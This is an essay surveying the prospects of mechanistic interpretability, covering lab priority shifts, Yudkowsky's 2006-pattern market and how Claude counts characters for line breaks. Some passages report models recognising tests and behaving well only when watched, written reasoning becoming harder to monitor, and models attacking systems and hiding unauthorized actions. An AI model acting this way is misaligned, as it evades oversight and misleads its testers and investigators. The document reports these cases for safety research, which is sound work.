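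Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down, as meteorologists do when they study weather systems without following every molecule. This means finding patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, and using them to monitor or change the model. They point out that a model often keeps much of its behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, which suggests to them that how the components are organised matters more than any single component. This approach may well be more useful, but it leaves largely unexplained how the model produces the behaviour.

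### Very many shallow circuits

A related view is that a large model is mostly a large collection of shallow circuits, each of which does something simple, such as recognising a phrase or recalling a fact. Training adds more of these circuits and makes them work together. The best evidence for this is the neurons that jointly determine the answer to a sum, because arithmetic has a simple general method and the models learned a collection of crude rules instead.

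On this view, a programmer could write each part of the model by hand, but not the whole model, because it has too many parts. Researchers would then keep finding circuits that a programmer could have written in an afternoon, and both sides of the argument about simple mechanisms would be partly right.

Shallow circuits can combine to produce sophisticated abilities. Logic gates are very simple, and engineers can combine them to carry out any computation. A language model can also use the results of one pass in the next, through the text it has written and the internal states that later positions attend to. So a long chain of shallow steps might carry out a search or form a plan, even if no single step does.

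For the same reason, the view is hard to test. Any computation can be described as a collection of simple steps if there is no limit on the number of steps. The view is informative only if people can understand the steps and explain how they combine, and there is much better evidence that they can do the first than the second.

### Long explanations in separate pieces

An explanation can be very long and still be useful if a person can read one part without the rest. Suppose a model has a million neurons and each needs a 50-word description. At 250 words a minute, a full-time reader would finish in about 20 months. But no one would need to read all of it, just as a programmer can fix a fault in the printer software without reading all the operating system's code.

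This works for software because programmers deliberately limit how its parts affect one another. The parts of a language model are also somewhat independent. Claude's step from a state to its capital still worked after researchers swapped the state, so a person could understand that step without knowing how Claude found the state. But many of the connections that matter for a behaviour are weak on their own, and a model can often compensate when a component fails, so someone might have to understand a great many other parts to know what one part does in every situation.

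Even a single neuron can have a long tail of rare behaviors. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that in rare cases also activates for tornadoes. The label "the Colorado neuron" would be right nearly every time the neuron was active, but it would leave out the kind of exception that Hendrycks and Hiscott have in mind.

### How much is enough

Another reply is that an explanation can leave out most of the model as long as it includes what matters. Participants in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an online debate soon after the first sparse autoencoder results, disagreed about how much of the model matters.

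One of them suggested that an explanation of a large model would need to account for about 99% of its performance on ordinary text, because GPT-2 small already achieves most of GPT-4's improvement over a model with its components ablated. This participant roughly estimated that if an explanation captured less than 98% of GPT-4's improvement over predicting from the frequencies of words or pairs of words, a model limited to what the explanation captured would perform no better than GPT-4's predecessor, GPT-3.5. The explanation could therefore miss everything that makes GPT-4 more capable than GPT-3.5.

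The other side answered that most of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 probably comes from a few crucial places where GPT-4 gets the answer right and GPT-3.5 doesn't, not from GPT-4 being slightly better everywhere. An explanation might cover those places and still miss a lot of routine prediction. Side effects of the ablation might also account for some of the lost performance. The first participant saw no reason to blame the ablation when the explanation could simply be wrong.

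Existing explanations fell well short of 99% even for single components. The participants discussed one of the heads in GPT-2 small that lower the score of a name. Its general role is to stop the model from copying a word that appeared earlier. When researchers restricted the head to that role, it kept 77% of its effect on predictions across ordinary text, the best such result one participant knew of. Under a more specific account of how the head does this, it kept 30 to 40%.

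One proposal from the debate could settle the argument, which a percentage of average performance can't do. Researchers would choose a task on which a large model is far better than a small one, work out an explanation from the large model, and build it into the small one. If the explanation is good, the small model should get about 80% of the way to the large model's performance.

This would test directly whether an explanation captures what makes the larger model more capable. Similar experiments steered base models into reasoning, but they kept the reasoning model running and used it to select the steps. In the proposed test, the steps would have to come from the explanation. There is good reason to prefer this test to counting how many neurons have clear labels, because a researcher with only a list of neuron labels would have nothing to build in.

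### Explanations that machines read

If AI systems can read and check an explanation, its length matters much less. In the compact proofs, a computer already checks every entry in the tables, and a person only has to understand the general argument and trust the checking program.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes how this might work for a powerful model. Software would record structure as it forms during training, then use it, along with the weights and a description of the likely inputs, to estimate how often the model would do something catastrophic. Developers could then train the model to reduce that estimate. If a failure happens once in a billion uses, a test on a million random inputs will almost certainly miss it, but an estimate based on the mechanism might not require anyone to have seen an example.

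The plan doesn't require anyone to understand the model at any stage, so the argument about terabytes and paragraphs is weaker against it. The long tail is still a problem, because the rare cases are the ones the estimate has to get right. The plan is also far from working on a language model, given how hard ARC found a network with 432 parameters.

An estimate of this kind would also not explain the model's capabilities. A developer might learn that the chance of a catastrophe is one in ten million and still not know how the model invents a proof. An AI system explaining that to a person would have to summarise, and the summary would again leave out exceptions. The system could at least write a new summary for each question and give the details to anyone who asked for them.

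### Google DeepMind's turn to practical problems

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain that the team now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, starts with the simplest methods, and measures progress on specific tasks. This was a retreat from mechanistic interpretability in general. The team's earlier decision, in March, was only to reduce its work on sparse autoencoders, although Hendrycks and Hiscott's opening sentences mistakenly present it as the broader retreat.

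Their main example is Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. When researchers subtracted a vector that represented being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The researchers repaired an important test while understanding very little of what was happening inside the model.

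The team gives reasons of two kinds for the change. Some concern what is possible. The members were disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including their own, and several obstacles still seemed far from a solution:

- Models may spread features over several layers, which makes superposition harder to undo.
- Modern models write long texts, hold conversations and use tools, so the process to be explained is far more complicated than a single pass.
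- Sparse autoencoders leave an error that shows no sign of disappearing.
- Models compensate for damage, so ablations give unclear results.
- Models that are readable by design remain too expensive at the largest scale.

Nanda and colleagues also prefer practical tests because they think artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly any mental work that people can, might arrive within two to five years. They especially value research that would be useful by then. But they say short feedback loops would matter even if such AI were 20 years away, because researchers without them can easily fool themselves. They spent much of 2024 improving how well sparse autoencoders reconstructed activations, and in hindsight they could not say what they had learned from the smaller errors about the method's usefulness.

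The decision is therefore some evidence about existing methods, because it came from people who had worked hard to make them succeed. It is much weaker evidence that no complete explanation exists. The team says it can't rule out success with more time and investment, and describes full reverse-engineering as one bet among several.

### The case for studying the network directly

Cammarata gives the best recent argument for continuing with the original goal. If neurons are readable as they are, the field did not need to turn to autoencoders, and the disappointing results from autoencoders are weak evidence about whether anyone can reverse-engineer a model.

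This would remove two of the obstacles on the DeepMind list, superposition and the error that autoencoders leave behind. It would also make the length of an explanation easier to manage, because people could study neurons and circuits one by one, as biologists study species, and AI agents could run the very large number of experiments needed to test each description. Cammarata reports that neurons look similarly clear in models with trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights are public. In the small samples he has examined most closely, about 97% of neurons were free of arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations.

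The argument doesn't remove the other obstacles. Clear neurons would not shorten a conversation with thousands of steps, and a model that has them can still compensate for damage. The 97% figure also leaves out weak activations, which may matter for unusual cases. As testingthewaters points out, nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether the results apply to models whose architecture is secret.

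Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis, and so far it has succeeded in describing parts. To answer Hendrycks and Hiscott, someone would have to use such descriptions to explain a difficult ability, including its exceptions. InceptionV1 would be a natural place to start, since Cammarata says the improved version is the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands. If that understanding is as good as it seems, he should be able to predict which unusual images the network will get wrong.

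### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand models' mechanisms completely. Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the previous year. The team now focuses on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models' thinking at other levels of abstraction.

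One reason is that people may soon learn less from what models write. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their thinking internally, developers will need tools that inspect activations. Another reason is that Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide unauthorized actions, and investigators want to know what a model was representing when it did so.

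These reasons are about urgency. A team that expected to understand models completely in ten years could make the same choice if it had to investigate an incident this month. The shift also began before Goodfire published its results, so it can't have been a response to them. But the shift does suggest that Anthropic doesn't expect a complete explanation soon enough to help with its current models, since such an explanation would be the best possible tool for investigating them.

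Both laboratories' decisions will affect what evidence becomes available. Research aimed at a particular failure can succeed with one vector or one well-chosen experiment, so it gives people little reason to spend years on the remaining exceptions. If fewer researchers attempt complete explanations, the lack of such explanations will be weaker evidence that they are impossible.

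## Yudkowsky's test: a pattern unknown to AI research in 2006

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both stopped treating a complete explanation as their main goal. Yudkowsky's prediction market, *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful internal pattern*, requires much less. It resolves to yes if anyone finds, inside a large language model, a single useful pattern whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. Yudkowsky chose 2006 as an arbitrary year before the rise of deep learning.

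### What would count

Yudkowsky starts with an experiment on GPT-J. Researchers reported finding where the model stored the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in France, and changing it to make the model place the tower in Rome. He objects that early AI programmers could have represented the edited fact as `in(Eiffel-Tower, Rome)`. GPT-J could also explain how to get from Berlin to the relocated tower, but the experiment did not show how it did that.

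He excludes many other possible discoveries for the same reason. A map inside the model wouldn't count, because video games stored coordinates long before 2006. A nearest-neighbour method, which classifies a new case by its resemblance to known ones, wouldn't count either, and neither would any learning algorithm that neuroscientists had already described. None of these was enough to let a program hold a realistic conversation.

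In the comments on the market, a trader asked for the simplest behaviour whose full explanation would count. Yudkowsky answered, "Being able to talk like a person." The trader had been studying small chess-playing models but doubted that they would qualify, since people already knew how to build chess engines. According to another exchange, about models of cause and effect, a new or more compact way to represent the effects of intervening in a system would count, but knowledge extracted from a language model in a known format would not if nobody understood how the model had learned it.

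Yudkowsky decides the outcome himself, and he sold his own bet on "no" to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. The play-money price implied a 30% chance of "yes" in January 2025 and 11% in mid-December 2025, when 802 people had traded and the market was still open. If a qualifying discovery had been equally likely in every month, the passage of time alone would have lowered the price to about 17%, so the traders had also become somewhat more pessimistic. But they were forecasting Yudkowsky's verdict as well as research progress, and a single purchase could move the price by three points.

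### Writing the algorithm by hand

Some people who share Yudkowsky's view argue that nobody really knows how a large model works, because nobody could write by hand the algorithms it has learned. They accept that by this standard nobody knows how the brain works either.

One objection is that people understand many things they can't build. A mechanic can diagnose a fault in an engine that only a factory could make, and a mathematician can check a proof she would never have found. Knowledge also comes in degrees, so someone who can't reproduce the whole of something may still know part of how it works. Being able to build something doesn't show that a person understands it either. AI companies build language models without understanding them, because training produces the algorithms.

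This reply doesn't answer the whole demand. Someone who can't build an engine may lack a factory or may not know how the engine works, and only the second is a gap in understanding. Software needs no factory, and a complete description of a procedure is close to being a program. Researchers who say they have explained how a model chooses a closing quotation mark should therefore be able to write the procedure down, and they can. If they claimed to have explained how a model chooses an approach to a proof but couldn't write down any of the procedure, they would at best have found where the choice happens.

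It would be reasonable to let the programmers copy the model's stored facts, since typing out millions of facts takes more patience than insight. With that allowance, hand-coding is a good test of a claim about one mechanism, but a poor test of whether anyone knows anything about the model as a whole.

### What every number meant in Deep Blue

*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to a book that Yudkowsky co-wrote, instead compares researchers' understanding of language models with engineers' understanding of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's engineers could have fully explained what every number in the program meant, and could have predicted with some confidence how changing a number would affect the program's behaviour. The supplement likens interpretability researchers to biochemists who suspect that a protein has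 something to do with Parkinson's disease. It estimates that these researchers have less than a thousandth of the understanding that Deep Blue's engineers had, though it says this isn't a calculated figure.

It also describes a demonstration that Yudkowsky applauded. Language models in 2024 often said that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, looked at which internal activations were strong in Llama-3.1-8B while it processed the question. Some of the strongest were associated with the September 11 attacks, with dates in general, or with Bible verses. The date 9/11 comes after 9/9, and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:9. When the researchers suppressed these activations, the model gave the right answer. Yudkowsky had never seen anyone debug a language model's thinking so directly, but he noted that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line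 program.

Researchers have since come closer to the Deep Blue standard for individual neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates each neuron and what the neuron adds to the residual stream. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. However, one example shows that a neuron's label can omit something Deep Blue's engineers would have known about their own numbers. A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds "John" both when the subject is the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel, but an automatically written description of when the neuron activates does not mention "John".

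Deep Blue's engineers couldn't have predicted all its moves without running it, or they could have beaten Kasparov themselves. But they could explain why it played well. It searched a huge number of positions and scored them by rules that people had written.

That explanation contains nothing that was unfamiliar in 2006. If researchers found all of Deep Blue inside a language model and could say what every number in it meant, they would fully meet the Deep Blue standard for that part of the model. Yudkowsky's market would still not resolve to yes, because the explanation would be complete but not new.

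### How Claude counts characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), one of the most detailed studies of a commercial model, provides a good candidate for the 2006 test. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line in text of fixed width, such as old emails and court rulings. A person can see the edge of the page, but Claude receives only tokens, which don't come with a count of their letters, and it has to infer the width from earlier lines.

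In their main example, the lines hold at most 50 characters, and the current one reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". That is 42 characters, so eight remain. The next word, "aluminum", needs nine with its space, and Claude correctly starts a new line. A programmer could write the rule like this:

```python
if column + 1 + len(next_word) > width:
    start_new_line()
```

Claude has to estimate all three quantities. It gets the current column from several attention heads in its first two layers. Each head attends to the last line break for a certain number of tokens, then begins to spread its attention over more recent tokens. The pattern of attention therefore indicates roughly how many tokens the line contains so far. The head in effect multiplies this number by four, the average number of characters in a token, and corrects the result if the recent tokens are unusually long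 or short. Different heads specialise in different distances. Five heads in the first layer together account for 93% of the variance in the true character count, and 11 heads across both layers account for 97%.

Claude stores the character count as a position along a twisting curve, rather than as a single number that grows with the count. The team found the curve by averaging Claude's activations for each count from 1 to 150, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among the averages. Such a curve is a simple example of a manifold, the mathematical term in the paper's title. Ten features cover it in overlapping stretches. For example, one is active at about 35 to 55 characters and another at about 45 to 65. The stretches get longer as the count rises.

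A curve is useful because an attention head can compare two positions on it by rotation. In a simplified version, suppose that the model represents a count $n$ as a point on a circle:

$$p(n) = (\cos \omega n,\ \sin \omega n)$$

where $\omega$ is the angle between neighbouring counts. To find out whether the line is nearly full, a head takes the point for the current column $i$, rotates it forward by $\varepsilon$ characters, and takes the dot product with the point for the line width $k$. The result is

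$$s = \cos\big(\omega\,(k - i - \varepsilon)\big)$$

which is highest when exactly $\varepsilon$ characters remain. This works for any width, provided that the counts don't go all the way round the circle. If the model stored each count as one number, the dot product would just multiply them. Column 42 of a 50-character line would score 2,100, and column 42 of an 80-character line would score 3,360, even though the second line has far more room left.

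Gurnee and colleagues found heads in Claude that do something very similar. They twist the curve for the current column until it lines up with the curve for the line width, at a small offset. A single head can't measure the remaining space precisely. One gave similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, as the formula would with an offset of 11, because both numbers are 6 away from 11. Claude combines about three such heads with different offsets, and together they distinguish all the distances that matter.

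Later layers compare the remaining space with the length of Claude's predicted next word. The two quantities vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, a boundary calculated from average activations predicted line breaks with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Testing the account

When the team removed the six dimensions that hold the column count, Claude's predictions became much worse only where the next token should have been a line break. They could also change whether Claude started a new line at the end of the "aluminum" passage by inserting the average activation for a different column.

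They also used what they had learned to disrupt Claude's line-break predictions. Some of the heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@", a marker in programmers' records of code changes, where it makes sense to start counting from a different place. The researchers predicted that "@@" would disturb the count in ordinary prose. Inserting it into the "aluminum" passage did disrupt Claude's prediction of a line break, which had previously had a probability of 0.79. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect. The few that caused serious disruption mostly came from code, and pairs that drew the heads' attention away tended to be more disruptive.

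The study does not explain how Claude determines the line width when earlier lines differ in length, or how it handles long words that take several tokens. It also gives much less detail on how Claude predicts that the next word is "aluminum". *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up study, found that a model's size alone does not determine how well it predicts line breaks, so some large models may not count characters as Claude does.

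### Place cells and word processors

Long before 2006, neuroscientists knew about place cells, neurons that become active when an animal is in a particular location. Claude's ten features resemble the place cells of an animal on a straight track. Other features, which respond to the amount of space left, resemble boundary cells, which are active at a certain distance from a wall. The features also cover longer stretches at higher counts, which is similar to how brains represent numbers. Gurnee and colleagues say these analogies are not perfect.

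Yudkowsky's rules exclude algorithms already known in neuroscience, so on a strict reading the resemblance to place cells rules the discovery out. A defender could reply that the market concerns what researchers understood in 2006, when nobody had described comparing two counts by twisting one rippled curve onto another. This would probably not persuade Yudkowsky, because the test is about what a pattern means. The patterns here represent the current column, the line width and the remaining space, all of which every word processor tracked in 2006.

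The study would probably fail the 2006 test even if place cells didn't exist, because line-breaking is an old and simple task. That failure would have nothing to do with how well the researchers explained how Claude does it.

### Other candidates

Most of the other candidates have equally clear precedents. Adding numbers by rotation relies on trigonometry, and a function vector resembles a procedure that one part of a program passes to another. One trader suggested the vectors that models use to track which attribute belongs to which person, but another replied that old AI programs did this with expressions such as `lives(Alice,Paris)`. A third trader proposed scaling laws, which are regular relationships between a model's performance and its size, data and computation. These are more recent, but they describe how well models perform rather than a pattern inside a model.

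Claude's shared workspace has a precedent in neuroscience. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes several close similarities, and the limits of the comparison, between it and the workspace that the two neuroscientists' theory attributes to the human brain. The theory was well known by 2006. A closer fit with the theory would help researchers understand what Claude's workspace does, but would also make the workspace less likely to count as new.

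The most interesting suggestion in the comments was an optimisation algorithm that researchers recovered from linear transformers, a simplified kind of transformer, and described as novel. It combines momentum, in which each step continues partly in the direction of the last one, with adjustments for how noisy the data are. It probably doesn't qualify, because the networks were not language models and the algorithm's components were familiar. But it shows that researchers can recover an algorithm they didn't already have in mind.

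Researchers usually label neurons from the texts that activate them, and these labels can use only ideas the labeller already has. If a neuron in Cammarata's audit represented something no one had a concept for, he would most likely have listed it among the few per cent not yet understood.

Even familiar patterns can be hard to recognise this way. Gurnee and colleagues at first found dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and could not tell them apart by reading examples. The differences became clear only when they tested the features on artificial text whose line width they controlled. An unfamiliar pattern would be even harder to recognise, because researchers would not know which property of the text to vary.

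### Familiar parts in a new arrangement

One trader raised a more general problem with the test. A neural network is made entirely of matrix multiplications and some simple non-linear functions. Perhaps its higher-level structure is likewise made of a dozen known mechanisms, so that only their organisation could be new, and even the mechanisms that organise the others might come from the same dozen.

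The transformer is one of the most important inventions in AI, yet it consists of dot products, weighted averages, softmax and simple neurons, all of which researchers knew about in 2006. Someone who had checked its design part by part for anything unfamiliar would have found nothing and overlooked the invention.

Whether a pattern is new therefore depends on how we describe it. A good language model is new if we describe it as "talking like a person", but not if we describe it as arithmetic, because every program is arithmetic. The Deep Blue supplement makes a related point about a car's differential, the mechanism that lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds. Someone who asks how a differential works wants to know about the gears, and an answer about quantum fields would be useless even if it were correct. Nobody knows what the equivalent of the gears is for a language model's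 ability to hold a conversation. It might consist entirely of copying, looking things up and other operations that programmers have always used.

The new element could also be the number of circuits. If realistic conversation depends on a vast collection of shallow circuits, a programmer in 2006 could have understood any one of them but could not have discovered them all. Researchers could then explain the ability completely by finding every circuit and working out how they combine, without finding a new kind of pattern.

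The trader with the largest bet on "yes" had a similar worry. He thought that if people came to understand everything language models do and the market still did not resolve to yes, then Yudkowsky's idea of an unknown pattern was probably incoherent. I would conclude only that the test measures new discoveries about cognition rather than how much of a capability researchers can explain. One strange but minor pattern could also resolve the market to yes even if researchers still could not explain how models hold a conversation.

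Yudkowsky's underlying argument is still serious. Language models can do things that no program could do in 2006, so they must have something those programs lacked, and we can't identify it by listing familiar mechanisms. But it may not be a new kind of pattern, because a new arrangement of old patterns, or a much larger number of them, might be enough.

Finding unfamiliar mechanisms would be most valuable as evidence that the known mechanisms are a representative sample, because a search that could detect only familiar procedures would never find unfamiliar ones.

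### A fairer test

A fairer test would measure what people can do with an explanation, regardless of its date. They might, for example, use it to predict behaviour that nobody has seen yet, which was one of the field's original hopes. One team could study the inside of a new model and list 100 things it will unexpectedly be able to do or get wrong. Another team, with access only to the model's answers, would make its own list. If both lists were equally accurate, studying the inside would have added nothing to the predictions.

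In the line-length study, the researchers correctly predicted that "@@" would disrupt the count. After finding one head that detects the approaching edge, they also correctly predicted that there must be others. Both predictions concerned one narrow skill in an existing model, which is far from anticipating a new ability.

Another possible test is to build a program from the explanation, using the model's stored facts but none of its weights, and measure how much of the model's ability the program reproduces. The account of line-breaking would do well on the counting, which a programmer can write in two lines, but it would not help choose the word "aluminum", which requires some knowledge of chemistry and English.

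The ability should be one that older programs lacked, but it could be much narrower than conversation. The trader with the largest bet on "yes" suggested explaining jokes, because researchers could study the parts one at a time and check their understanding as they went. If they could then write a program that explained new jokes nearly as well as the original model, that would be good evidence that they understood how the model did it, even if a programmer in 2006 would have recognised every step.
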